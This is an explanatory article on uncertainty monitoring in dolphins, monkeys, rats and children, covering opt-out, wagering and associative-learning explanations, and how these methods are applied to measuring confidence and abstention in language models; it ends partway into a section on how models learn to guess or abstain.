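# Uncertainty monitoring in animals and self-knowledge in language models

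## The question, the basic designs and the terms

Uncertainty monitoring is the ability to judge, in the middle of a task, how likely one is to get it right. People can say how sure they are, but other animals can't, so since the 1990s psychologists have given dolphins, monkeys, rats and other species the option to skip hard tests and recorded when they use it. AI researchers have since adapted these experiments for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can describe their own uncertainty in words, but there are good reasons not to take their descriptions at face value.

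J. D. Smith and colleagues published the first of the animal experiments in 1995, using a bottlenose dolphin. The psychologist Robert Hampton describes a trial in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009). The dolphin hears a tone and should press the left paddle if the tone is exactly 2,100 Hz, or the right paddle if it is any lower. Pressing a third paddle drops the trial and brings up an easy tone of 1,200 Hz instead. In this example the tone is 2,090 Hz, so close to 2,100 Hz that the dolphin would probably press left and be wrong, and it presses the third paddle.

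A single press like this means very little. But if the dolphin, over many trials, reserves the third paddle for tones it would have got wrong, something in the dolphin separates the tones it can judge from those it can't. The dolphin may be tracking its own knowledge, or it may simply have learned to avoid tones near 2,100 Hz because they rarely earned a reward. Most of the research since 1995 is an attempt to tell these explanations apart.

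### Monitoring and control

Metacognition means monitoring one's own perception, memory or knowledge, and using the result to control behaviour. In Hampton's example, a student preparing for an exam finds that she has forgotten some definitions after one study session, and studies them again. During the exam, she skips the questions she is unsure of and comes back to them later. Noticing that she has forgotten a definition is monitoring, and studying it again is control. Monitoring can occur without control, as when someone knows they haven't learned the last chapter but goes to bed anyway.

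Psychologists often describe metacognition using a two-level scheme by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, which *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* takes as its starting point. Remembering and perceiving happen at the object level of the mind. The meta-level above it contains an imperfect model of these processes. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down.

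In behavioural experiments, researchers can observe only control and have to infer monitoring. Research on language models has had the opposite problem. Researchers had shown many times that they could extract a confidence signal from a model's outputs, but had not established whether the model itself used that signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments designed to test this.

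AI researchers use the word more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition; many papers use the term for any model that reviews and revises its output. This requires much less than what the student does, since a model could revise every answer without distinguishing the ones that needed it. Psychologists have their own dispute about whether acting on uncertainty counts as metacognition in a creature with no concept of its own mind.

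### Three designs

Researchers usually study metacognition in people by asking them. In animals, they have relied mostly on three kinds of behaviour: avoiding hard problems, gambling on success and looking for missing information (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*).

In an opt-out design, the subject may take a test or decline it. A right answer typically earns a large reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns a small, guaranteed reward. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* suggests that declining under these terms may be equivalent to a person saying "I do not know".

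If a right answer earns R, a wrong answer earns nothing and declining earns s, a subject that wants as much food as possible should take the test whenever its chance of being right is above s/R. With four raisins for a right answer and one for declining, that threshold is 25%. With three raisins for declining, it rises to 75%. The number of tests an animal declines therefore depends on the rewards as well as on what it knows, so which tests it declines is more informative than how many.

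In a wagering design, the subject answers and also bets on the answer. Kornell, Son and Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine, and had them touch the one picture that had appeared in the first set. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* recounts that the monkey then chose between a high-confidence icon, which gave a large reward only if the answer was right, and a low-confidence icon, which gave a small reward either way. In other experiments, the subject bet before taking the test.

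In an information-seeking design, the subject can get missing information before it chooses. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* compares this to a cook who checks the recipe at every step the first time and hardly at all by the tenth. In the usual version for apes and monkeys, food is hidden in one of several opaque tubes, and the animal can bend down and look through them before choosing, which it needs to do only if it didn't see where the food went.

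### Hampton's four criteria

Hampton sets out four conditions that any laboratory demonstration of metacognition has to meet:

1. There is a primary response, the answer to the test itself, which the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency. For the dolphin this is the left or right paddle.
2. Accuracy on the primary response varies. A dolphin that always answered correctly would leave the experimenter with nothing to compare its opt-outs to.
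3. There is a second observable response, such as the third paddle, from which the experimenter can infer that the subject is monitoring or regulating the first.
4. The experimenter checks whether the two responses actually correlate. Were the tests that the subject declined ones that it would have failed?

The last condition is hard to check because a declined test has no answer to score. One solution is to include forced tests, which the subject has to take, and compare them with chosen tests, which it could have declined. If the subject declines the tests it would probably fail, it will be more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. Hampton thinks the check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for instance by asking about material that was not in training.

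These conditions concern only behaviour, so they can apply to a dolphin. They are also fairly easy to satisfy. Hampton judged that monkeys, dolphins and rats had clearly met them by 2009, but argued in the same paper that most or all of the results might still depend on public cues (signs of difficulty that an onlooker could use equally well), with no access to a private state.

### Calibration and sensitivity

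A subject's numerical confidence ratings can be judged separately on calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the proportion of correct answers. For example, about three quarters of the answers given at 75% confidence should be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

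Suppose three people answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right and four wrong. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| | On the six right answers | On the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% on all | 60% on all | 60% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 95% on all | 85% on all | 91% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Cleo | 80% on five, 30% on one | 80% on one, 30% on three | 60% | 0.04 | 0.79 |

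Ann is perfectly calibrated, because she always says 60% and is right 60% of the time, but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to throw out. Ben is badly overconfident, yet a listener who learned to distrust his 85% would catch every mistake. Cleo is fairly well calibrated, and her confidence also separates her right answers from her wrong ones fairly well.

The table uses two standard measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. Cleo's answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The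 right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (15 + 4)/24, or 19/24.

Real models can be much like Ben. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which was overconfident on multiple-choice questions but still reached an AUROC of 0.778. Google's Gemma 4 31B shows an extreme version of Ann's flat confidence, without her calibration. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), the model rated its confidence out of 100 on a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and more than 98% of its ratings were exactly 100.

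An ordinary opt-out experiment provides evidence about sensitivity but almost none about calibration, because a dolphin that presses the third paddle does not report a level of confidence, such as 40%. Comparing sensitivity between subjects takes care because sensitivity tends to depend on how well each subject performs the task. Liu and colleagues describe the usual correction, which divides meta-d′, a measure of sensitivity, by d′, a measure of task performance.

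### What a language model offers in place of a lever press

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that they add up to one. The system then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

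This lets researchers measure answer-probability confidence with little extra work. Kumaran and colleagues gave models factual questions with four numbered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and read off the probabilities of the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the model put 0.8 on the option it chose, its confidence was 0.8. Open-ended questions need an extra step because a free answer can take many forms. Steyvers and Peters describe a common solution, in which the model writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true" as against "false".

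The raw probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers rescale them. They divide all the scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and choose the constant that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues arrived at 4.1. If two options have scores 4.1 apart, rescaling with this temperature lowers the probability of the higher-scoring one from about 98% to about 73%, but that option still ranks first.

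Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. In the same experiments, the researchers showed each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and asked it to place its confidence in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Other studies ask for a number between 0 and 100.

In language models, abstention is the closest equivalent to the third paddle. Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option and told the model to choose it if it saw no clearly correct answer. They also warned it, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option. How often a model abstains depends on instructions like these, much as how often an animal opts out depends on the rewards. It also varies a lot between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

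The three measures agree only in part. Across the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the correlation between answer-probability and verbal confidence was about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran's later study tested four models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, on two sets of questions. Answer-probability confidence had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. Verbal confidence in labelled classes had an AUROC between 0.53, barely better than guessing, and 0.65. Verbal confidence was considerably better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer or withdraw it. For many widely used systems, though, verbal confidence is the only measure outsiders can get, because the companies don't release the probabilities.

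Answer-probability confidence also differs in kind from the other two, because the researcher measures it from outside the model. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, points out that a model has no direct access to its token probabilities while it is deciding what to write, since its final layer produces them. It may have access to some earlier signal that correlates with them. A high probability on the right answer therefore shows that the model has the knowledge, but researchers need a second behaviour, such as abstaining, to tell whether the model monitors that knowledge. Language models have an advantage over animals as subjects here, because researchers can record a model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain. In most animal studies, opting out is itself the measure of confidence.

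### Why use tests made for animals

Ackerman applies methods from animal research to language models because their fluency makes their self-reports hard to trust. Models learn from a substantial fraction of everything people have written, including a great deal about being unsure. When a model writes "I'm not certain about this one", the sentence may reflect some assessment of what it knows, or it may just be what a person would plausibly have written there. Ackerman calls models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports". *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also warns that asking a model about its awareness does not guarantee genuine introspection.

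Tests designed for subjects that can't speak avoid this problem because they don't rely on what the subject says about itself. When applied to a language model, they measure whether it declines the questions it would have got wrong, which it can't do just by talking fluently about doubt.

A language model may have read a great deal about which subjects people find hard, so it could decline a question about an obscure scientific prize because most people wouldn't know the answer. Ackerman tries to correct for this by taking into account each question's topic and length and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people could answer it. The same worry applies to the dolphin, which may have learned only to avoid tones near 2,100 Hz.

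## Perceptual tests with an opt-out response: a dolphin and rhesus macaques

The dolphin in the 1995 experiment was Natua, who lived at the Dolphin Research Center in Grassy Key, Florida. He earned a fish for each right answer, as the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming recounts in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014). A wrong answer led to a timeout, during which he could earn no fish.

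Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, review the experiment and its problems. Natua had to give the High response to a repeating tone of 2,100 Hz and the Low response to any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. The experimenters varied the tones to find his threshold, the point at which he could no longer tell a slightly lower tone from the 2,100 Hz tone.

Natua mostly answered Low on the easier low tones. On tones just under 2,100 Hz he mostly answered High, as he did at 2,100 Hz itself, so he got most of the hardest low tones wrong. In between, he gave the two answers equally often, and his accuracy was about chance. He used the third paddle most in this range, and his opt-outs peaked at 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, about an eighth of the step between neighbouring piano keys.

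Natua also behaved differently near his threshold. On easy trials he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the equipment, but on hard ones he slowed down and wavered between the paddles. The researchers combined these behaviours into a hesitation score, which rose and fell with pitch in much the same way as his opt-outs. Smith and colleagues note that the psychologist Edward Tolman described similar "lookings and runnings back and forth" in 1927 and thought they might give behaviourists a way to define consciousness in animals.

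The hesitation makes it less likely that Natua was pressing the third paddle by rote, but it doesn't show that he knew he was unsure. If he had learned two habits, one for each paddle, and a tone triggered both about equally, he might waver without assessing anything.

### The shape of the curve

Most experiments of this kind produce similar graphs. The horizontal axis runs from stimuli for which one primary response is clearly correct to stimuli for which the other is. Along this axis, the first response becomes less common and the second more common, so their curves cross. The opt-out curve is a hump that peaks at or near the crossing.

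Researchers usually describe this picture using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose that a tone of t Hz doesn't always sound the same to the dolphin. It leaves an impression of pitch that varies from trial to trial around t, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The dolphin has two cut-offs, c₁ and c₂. He answers Low if the impression is below c₁, High if it is above c₂, and opts out if it lands in between. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, then

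P(opt out) = Φ((c₂ − t)/σ) − Φ((c₁ − t)/σ).

This is largest when t is halfway between the cut-offs, where High and Low are also equally likely. The table shows an example with made-up values. σ is 20 Hz, and the cut-offs are 2,076 and 2,096 Hz, chosen so that the peak falls where Natua's did.

| Tone | Low | Opt out | High | Accuracy when he answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 Hz | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
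| 2,050 Hz | 90% | 9% | 1% | 99% |
| 2,066 Hz | 69% | 24% | 7% | 91% |
| 2,086 Hz | 31% | 38% | 31% | 50% |
| 2,100 Hz | 12% | 31% | 58% | 83% |

(Percentages are rounded.)

Even at 2,086 Hz, this imaginary dolphin opts out on only 38% of trials, because the same tone sometimes sounds clearly high or clearly low to him. He would opt out more often if the cut-offs were farther apart, but his opt-outs would still peak at the same frequency as long as the midpoint between the cut-offs stayed the same.

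The model fits the behaviour well, but a good fit doesn't show what kind of mental process sets the cut-offs. Some researchers had taken it as evidence that the process must be simple. Smith and colleagues object that the same equations would fit the responses of a person consciously rating her own confidence. They are right, but for the same reason the fit isn't evidence for their own interpretation either.

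### Macaques and pixel density

In *The uncertain response in humans and animals*, Smith, Shields and colleagues (1997) repeated their experiment with vision instead of hearing, testing two rhesus macaques and a group of people. Subjects judged whether a box of lit pixels on a computer screen was dense or sparse. The monkeys answered by moving a cursor with a joystick. An error led to a timeout, and a third response let them skip the current trial and move to an easier one.

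The study had two versions. The first used a threshold method, which concentrates on the difficulty levels where the subject starts to make mistakes. People escaped from the difficult trials that left them unsure what they had seen, and both monkeys did the same. The second used the method of constant stimuli, in which a fixed set of difficulty levels repeats in mixed order. Some people again escaped from the hard trials, but one person rarely escaped and did worse than good use of the option would have allowed. The monkeys differed in a similar way.

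With only two monkeys, individual differences like these make it hard to generalise about the species. They also make negative results harder to interpret. The person who rarely escaped could presumably feel unsure but seldom used the option, so a monkey that rarely opts out may still be able to monitor its uncertainty.

### Judging whether two displays match

In both the dolphin and the pixel-density experiments, the difficult trials always used similar stimuli, so an animal could learn that responses to tones of around 2,086 Hz, or to boxes with a certain density, often go unrewarded. Shields and colleagues designed a same-different task in 1997 to rule this out.

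As Smith and colleagues describe it, a rhesus monkey saw two rectangles filled with random lit pixels. It had to respond Same if their densities matched and Different if they didn't, or it could decline the trial. The computer adjusted the size of the difference according to the monkey's recent performance to keep the task hard. It also mixed trials at several overall densities. A matching pair might be sparse on one trial and dense on the next, so the monkey had to compare the two rectangles rather than respond to a particular density.

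The curves looked the same as before. The monkeys mostly responded Different when the densities were far apart and Same when they were equal, and they declined most often when the difference was almost too small to see. Six people also did the task, and their performance profiles correlated with those of the two monkeys at 0.98.

This result rules out that the monkeys had just learned to avoid one kind of picture. But they could still have relied on a learned cue, such as how different the two rectangles looked. A monkey could learn that nearly identical rectangles tend to lead to a timeout, much as Natua could have learned this about tones just under 2,100 Hz.

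Smith and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that how much thought an opt-out involves depends on how much thought the declined judgement requires. In their extreme example, if an animal reported being unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular, nobody would say that it was merely reacting to a stimulus. They accept that people will disagree about whether judging sameness is abstract enough for this argument to work. The experiment makes the simple explanation more complicated, and how much that matters depends on how simple one expected the explanation to be.

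### The case for uncertainty monitoring

The researchers base part of their case on how closely the results match across species. When people did a version of Natua's task, they opted out sparingly and mainly near threshold, and his results were almost identical to theirs. The people consistently said they had opted out because they were unsure of the answer. The researchers argue that if uncertainty produces this pattern in people, it is reasonable to suspect that something similar produces it in dolphins and monkeys.

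This argument by analogy is only as strong as the assumption that similar behaviour has similar causes. The task leaves little room for subjects to behave differently, because any subject that finds the middle trials hard and has some reason to avoid them will opt out most often on those trials. The experimenters could also explain the third response to the people, whereas the animals had to learn what it was for from its consequences.

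Young children are a useful intermediate comparison. Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, asked children aged about four and a half to give blue presents to one cartoon mouse and pink presents to another. The colours ranged in 20 steps from pure blue to pure pink. If a child didn't know whose present it was, they could give it to a helper, who would pass it to the right mouse. The children got a sticker after every five presents regardless of performance, so asking for help earned no extra stickers.

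The 17 children in the analysis asked for help most often on colours near the middle of the range, and the worse they did at a given colour, the more they tended to ask (the correlation was −0.49). They were less precise than adults or monkeys usually are, and asked for help across roughly the middle third of the range. One child asked for help only once and another never did. The children had been told to use the helper if they didn't know, so the study is better evidence that the design works with small children than that the monkeys understood it the same way.

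Smith and colleagues also argue that being undecided is special. Animals respond to their internal states all the time, and a pigeon that pecks for food when it is hungry doesn't need to know anything about its own mind. They ask the reader to imagine a pigeon that could instead report that it couldn't tell whether it was hungry, but was "perhaps a little peckish". They think this would be much more sophisticated, and that an animal at threshold is doing something like it. The example illustrates well what they mean by uncertainty monitoring, but it is disputed whether an animal pressing a third paddle is reporting its indecision, as the imaginary pigeon is, or has only learned when pressing it is to its advantage.

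Smith, Shields and Washburn (2003) reviewed the early work in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* and concluded that explanations based only on stimuli could not account for the results. They thought the animals set their cut-offs through a controlled, higher-level decision process, but left open whether the animals had any feeling of uncertainty. Science News' *Unsure Minds* (2003) reported that 21 commentaries with a wide range of opinions appeared alongside the review, and that one camp agreed with Smith's team that some animals consciously think about uncertain situations.

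### A third category for middling stimuli

The main weakness of the design is that answers to the hardest stimuli are also rewarded least often. In the table above, the imaginary dolphin gets almost every answer right at 2,050 Hz but only half right at 2,086 Hz. So at 2,086 Hz, pressing either of the first two paddles brings a timeout about half the time, while pressing the third brings an easy tone and probably a fish. An animal that repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't would learn to press the third paddle for tones that sound like 2,086 Hz.

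An animal that did this would be sorting the tones into three categories, with the Low paddle for low tones, the High paddle for high tones and the third for middling ones. It wouldn't need to assess its chances of being right. Smith and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own experiment, suggesting that the hard tones may have become slightly unpleasant for Natua and that he may have learned to escape them.

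Smith and colleagues' best reply is that some tasks have no middle category to learn. Orange lies between red and yellow, so an animal could learn a separate response for it. But suppose the subject must report whether a sound occurred, and the sound is so faint that the subject hears it only half the time. Every trial contains either the sound or silence, and Smith and colleagues say the only thing between the two is being unable to tell which it was.

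This shows that there need not be a middle category of stimuli. But an animal responds to how a stimulus seems to it, and that can vary by degrees even when there are only two possible stimuli. A faint sound might leave a strong impression on one trial and a weak one on the next, and silence might sometimes leave a weak impression too. If weak impressions have often led to timeouts, the animal could learn to opt out whenever it has one. In the signal detection model, the animal might recognise impressions between the two cut-offs as uncertain, or it might just have learned a third response to them, and the curve would look the same either way.

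The two explanations make different predictions when conditions change. Suppose a noisy pump in Natua's pool made all the tones harder to judge. If he was monitoring his chances of being right, he should start opting out over a wider range of impressions, since more of them would be unreliable. If he had learned a fixed response to a certain range, that range should stay the same until new rewards and timeouts changed it. An experiment that always uses the same tones under the same conditions can't distinguish between the two explanations. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Adaptively Monitor Uncertainty While Multi-Tasking* (Smith, Redford and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges a related criticism, that an animal trained at length on one kind of stimulus may learn a strategy that works only for that task.

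The lack of forced tests weakens the evidence further. Beran and colleagues note that in their group's experiments with monkeys, the opt-out response was available on every trial. The experimenters could therefore show that the animals opted out more at the levels where they made more mistakes, but not that, among trials with the same stimulus, an animal opted out of the ones it would have got wrong. An onlooker who knew only the pitch of each tone and how often Natua had failed at that pitch could have produced the same hump.

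## Reinforcement history as an explanation of opting out

Animals tend to repeat responses that have earned them food. Psychologists call an explanation associative if it relies only on this kind of learning. Several psychologists have argued that such explanations can account for most of the opt-out results, even when an animal does better on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take.

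One associative explanation is that Natua learned to press the third paddle for middling tones. Other associative models require even less of the animal, which learns only how much reward each primary response brings for different stimuli. Opting out has the same value for every stimulus, so the animal opts out whenever neither primary response has a higher value.

### Choosing the highest value

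Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe a model of this kind. It assumes that the animal's perception is noisy and that the animal makes whichever response brings the most reward, on average, for stimuli that seem like the current one.

Suppose an animal has to tell apart two equally common stimuli. It perceives one at 0.5 on average and the other at −0.5, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The category boundary is 0. The right answer is High for the first stimulus and Low for the second. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and opting out 0.62.

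If the stimulus seems to be at x on a trial, the average payoff for High is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) by Bayes' theorem, and the average payoff for Low is 1 minus this.

| How the stimulus seems | Value of High | Value of Low | Value of opting out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.62 | Low |
| −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | Opt out |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.62 | Opt out |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.62 | High |

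The animal therefore opts out when the stimulus seems to lie within 0.5 of the boundary.

Now consider only the trials with the first stimulus, which the animal perceives at 0.5 on average. On a forced test it is right whenever the stimulus seems to be above 0, which happens 69% of the time. When it can opt out, there are three possible outcomes:

- The stimulus seems to be above 0.5 (50% of trials), and the animal correctly answers High.
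- It seems to be between −0.5 and 0.5 (34%), and the animal declines the test.
- It seems to be below −0.5 (16%), and the animal wrongly answers Low.

So it takes 66% of the tests and gets 76% of those right (50/66). It would have got only 56% of the declined tests right.

The dolphin and pixel-density experiments couldn't show that an animal was selective in this way among trials with the same stimulus. This imaginary animal is selective, but it has no representation of uncertainty. It picks the largest of three values it learned from past rewards.

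That is a problem for what had been the field's main safeguard, Inman and Shettleworth's 1999 proposal to compare accuracy on chosen and forced tests. They assumed that an animal without metacognition would do equally well on both. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*, had already used a similar model to show that this assumption was wrong. In their version, each primary response weakens exponentially with distance from the stimuli for which it was rewarded, while the opt-out response has a constant strength. Smith had led the dolphin experiment and perhaps had the most to lose from this criticism.

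### Fitting the model to rats

Jozefowiez and colleagues tested their model on data that Foote and Crystal had published in 2007 from three rats. The rats heard a noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds and judged whether it was short or long. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none and declining to answer earned three.

At first the model predicted that the rats would never decline. Even a random guess is right half the time, so it earns three pellets on average, the same as declining, and any better guess earns more. Because the rats did decline some tests, the researchers added risk aversion, the well-documented preference of many animals for a certain reward over a gamble with the same average. In the revised model, a reward of A pellets has a subjective value of A^c, and the best fit had c = 0.46. This makes three pellets worth 73% as much as six to the rat, so it should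 decline whenever its chance of being right is below 73%.

The revised model matched the proportion of declined tests fairly well, but it predicted too few for the easiest noises. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that the model shows rather better "metacognition" than the rats do, because it predicted higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced tests at every level of difficulty, while the real rats were more accurate on chosen tests only at the hardest.

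They consider the mismatch irrelevant, because they only wanted to show that a model without metacognition could meet the usual criteria for it. The model does meet them, which is a problem for anyone who treats those criteria as sufficient. But it is less convincing as an explanation of what these rats did. The researchers chose c to match the number of declined tests, so that match is weak evidence for the model. They could have tested it better by measuring the rats' risk aversion separately, for example by offering a choice between three certain pellets and a 50% chance of six.

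### Extending the model to memory

In a typical memory test, an animal sees a picture and has to pick it out after a delay. Jozefowiez and colleagues modelled forgetting as noise that grows with the delay. Their first simulation didn't match real animals, which opt out more as the delay grows. The simulated opt-outs rose and then fell, because more noise makes a memory more likely to land far from the boundary, where it resembles a clear memory, possibly of the wrong picture.

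They solved this by letting the simulated animal also use the length of the delay, so that it could learn different values for short and long delays. It then opted out more as the delay grew and was more accurate on the tests it chose to take. A memory study in pigeons gives this fix some independent support. The pigeons opted out more after long delays without becoming any more accurate on the tests they took, as one would expect if they were responding to the delay itself.

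Crystal and Foote offer a simpler account in an article also called *Metacognition in animals* (2009). A memory leaves a trace that fades, and the animal's tendency to answer fades with it. The animal opts out once this tendency is weaker than its tendency to opt out, which stays constant.

They also reject the argument that, because a memory is internal, such an animal must be monitoring it. All representations are internal, including the one the animal uses to pick out the picture. To show metacognition, they argue, an experiment must provide evidence of a second representation, such as knowing that one doesn't remember, in addition to the weak memory. Foote and Crystal originally presented their rats as evidence of metacognition but later accepted that the 2008 model applied to their data.

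### Opting out for no food

The models work only if the opt-out response has some value, and in many experiments it earns food directly. Beran and colleagues tried to remove this reward in 2006. Two rhesus monkeys judged whether a display of one to nine dots had more or fewer dots than a set number. Opting out earned no food, hint or easy trial, and only brought up the next random display. The monkeys still opted out most often when the number of dots was close to the set number.

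Crystal and Foote point to two remaining sources of value in opting out. The monkeys opted out by moving a joystick down, and in earlier experiments this movement had earned them food. Opting out also avoided the 20-second timeout for a wrong answer. In Crystal and Foote's simulation of the task, opting out some of the time yielded more food per minute than never opting out.

To see how large this incentive is, suppose a monkey earns an average of six pellets a minute, and opting out never earns food but takes as long as answering. During a 20-second timeout, the monkey loses the chance to earn two pellets. If p is its chance of being right, answering earns p pellets on average and loses 2(1 − p) to timeouts, so the monkey should opt out whenever p is below two thirds.

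Smith and colleagues reply that this works only if the monkey is selective. A monkey that opted out on every trial would never eat, and opting out on easy trials would delay its next pellet. So they argue that the monkey needs some way to monitor difficulty or the risk of error, and that the associative explanation assumes this ability.

But in the worked example, the animal is selective simply by comparing three learned values. Smith and colleagues are right that an incentive to be selective doesn't explain how an animal does it, but the associative models offer an explanation.

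### Delaying and reordering the feedback

If opting out depends on which responses earned rewards, it should be harder to learn when the animal can't tell which response earned what. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues tested this with two monkeys that judged whether boxes of pixels were sparse or dense. The monkeys received no feedback until the end of each block of four trials, when they got all the food they had earned and then all the timeouts, regardless of the order they had earned them in.

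One of the two monkeys still opted out adaptively, and it continued to do so in new density ranges where it had received immediate feedback only on the easiest displays.

Sparse was the right answer for levels 1 to 13 of the 26 density levels, but this monkey switched from mostly answering Sparse to mostly answering Dense at about level 9. As a result, it was right on 95% of the level 6 displays it attempted and only 24% of those at level 13, yet it opted out equally often at both levels. Its opt-out rate was roughly symmetrical around level 9, where it was most torn between the two answers, and was almost unrelated to how often it was right.

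Smith and colleagues take this as evidence against associative explanations, which they say predict the most opt-outs where the rewards are poorest. The result counts against a simple version, in which the monkey avoids whatever has gone badly. But a monkey that accurately monitored its chance of being right would also have opted out much more at level 13 than at level 6. This monkey seems to have tracked its indecision instead, and often failed to notice when it was confidently wrong.

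Indecision also fits response competition, an explanation in which an animal opts out by default because no primary response is strong enough. Crystal and Foote explain the results this way. No matter how the monkey learned to sort the displays, its tendencies to answer Sparse and Dense were both weak near its switching point, so a constant tendency to opt out would be stronger than either.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, made the test harder by giving humans and monkeys a series of qualitatively different tasks. As Smith and colleagues describe it, a monkey trained on pixel density might then have to judge the length of lines or the shape of ellipses, and some of these tasks could not be solved by density. Feedback again came late and out of order. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials, which the researchers thought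 ruled out learning by simple association. Separate experiments test whether an opt-out response transfers to a new task.

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement learning model could reproduce the main findings of Couchman and colleagues, along with several other results that researchers had cited against associative models.

Delayed feedback makes associative learning harder but doesn't rule it out, because the feedback still carries some information about which responses were right. Suppose an animal gives all four responses in a block equal credit for the total reward. A wrong answer lowers that total, so over many blocks, responses that are often wrong will end up with lower values than responses that are usually right. The animal would learn slowly, but these monkeys did thousands of trials.

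### Adding a memory load

Researchers can also compare the responses by distracting the animal and seeing which ones are disrupted. In *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (Smith, Coutinho and colleagues, 2013), four macaques judged pixel density, sometimes while doing a memory task. In one version of the density task, they could answer Sparse or Dense or opt out. In the other, a Middle response for displays of medium density replaced the opt-out response.

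The Middle response served as a control. If opting out is just a learned response to middling stimuli, a distracting memory task should disrupt it and the Middle response about equally. Instead, the task disrupted opting out far more than it disrupted the Sparse, Middle or Dense responses. The researchers conclude that opting out draws on working memory and attention in a way that the other responses don't.

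This result is better evidence against the third-category explanation than any of the curves, because the two accounts make different predictions about it. The associative models don't predict it either, because they don't include working memory or attention.

Distraction disrupted opting out more than Middle responses, but this doesn't show that the monkeys were thinking about their own minds. Weighing several options may require working memory even if none of them concerns one's own knowledge. And a Middle response can earn food, whereas opting out brought these monkeys only the next trial. If distraction most disrupts weakly rewarded habits, it would disrupt opting out more for that reason. The experimenters could test this by rewarding the Middle response as poorly as opting out and seeing whether the difference remains.

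### The same numbers from two explanations

Smith and colleagues point out that a signal detection model can fit the data well without revealing the mental process behind them, and the same is true of the associative models. In the worked example, a right answer is worth 1, so the value of the better primary response is also the animal's chance of being right. The animal can therefore be described as opting out when neither answer is worth more than 0.62, or when it is less than 62% confident. Both descriptions give the same percentages throughout. For example, raising the value of opting out to 0.73 would double the width of the opt-out range, and so would requiring 73% confidence.

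Many researchers still prefer the associative description. Crystal and Foote appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule in animal psychology against assuming a complex mental process where a simpler one would do. Jozefowiez and colleagues add that metacognition, as usually described, explains little because nobody has specified how it produces the behaviour. They want supporters of metacognition to build a model that includes it and fits the data better than models without it.

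That is a reasonable demand, but the comparison has to use data on which the models disagree. Another graph showing that animals opt out most at middle difficulties won't help. The memory-load experiment is more useful, and a sudden change in conditions, like the imaginary noisy pump in Natua's pool, would be too.

### How language models learn to guess or abstain

Jozefowiez and colleagues imagine a creature that really has metacognition. It can take a test that pays $100 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, or it can decline and get nothing. It should take the test even if it knows it doesn't know the answer.

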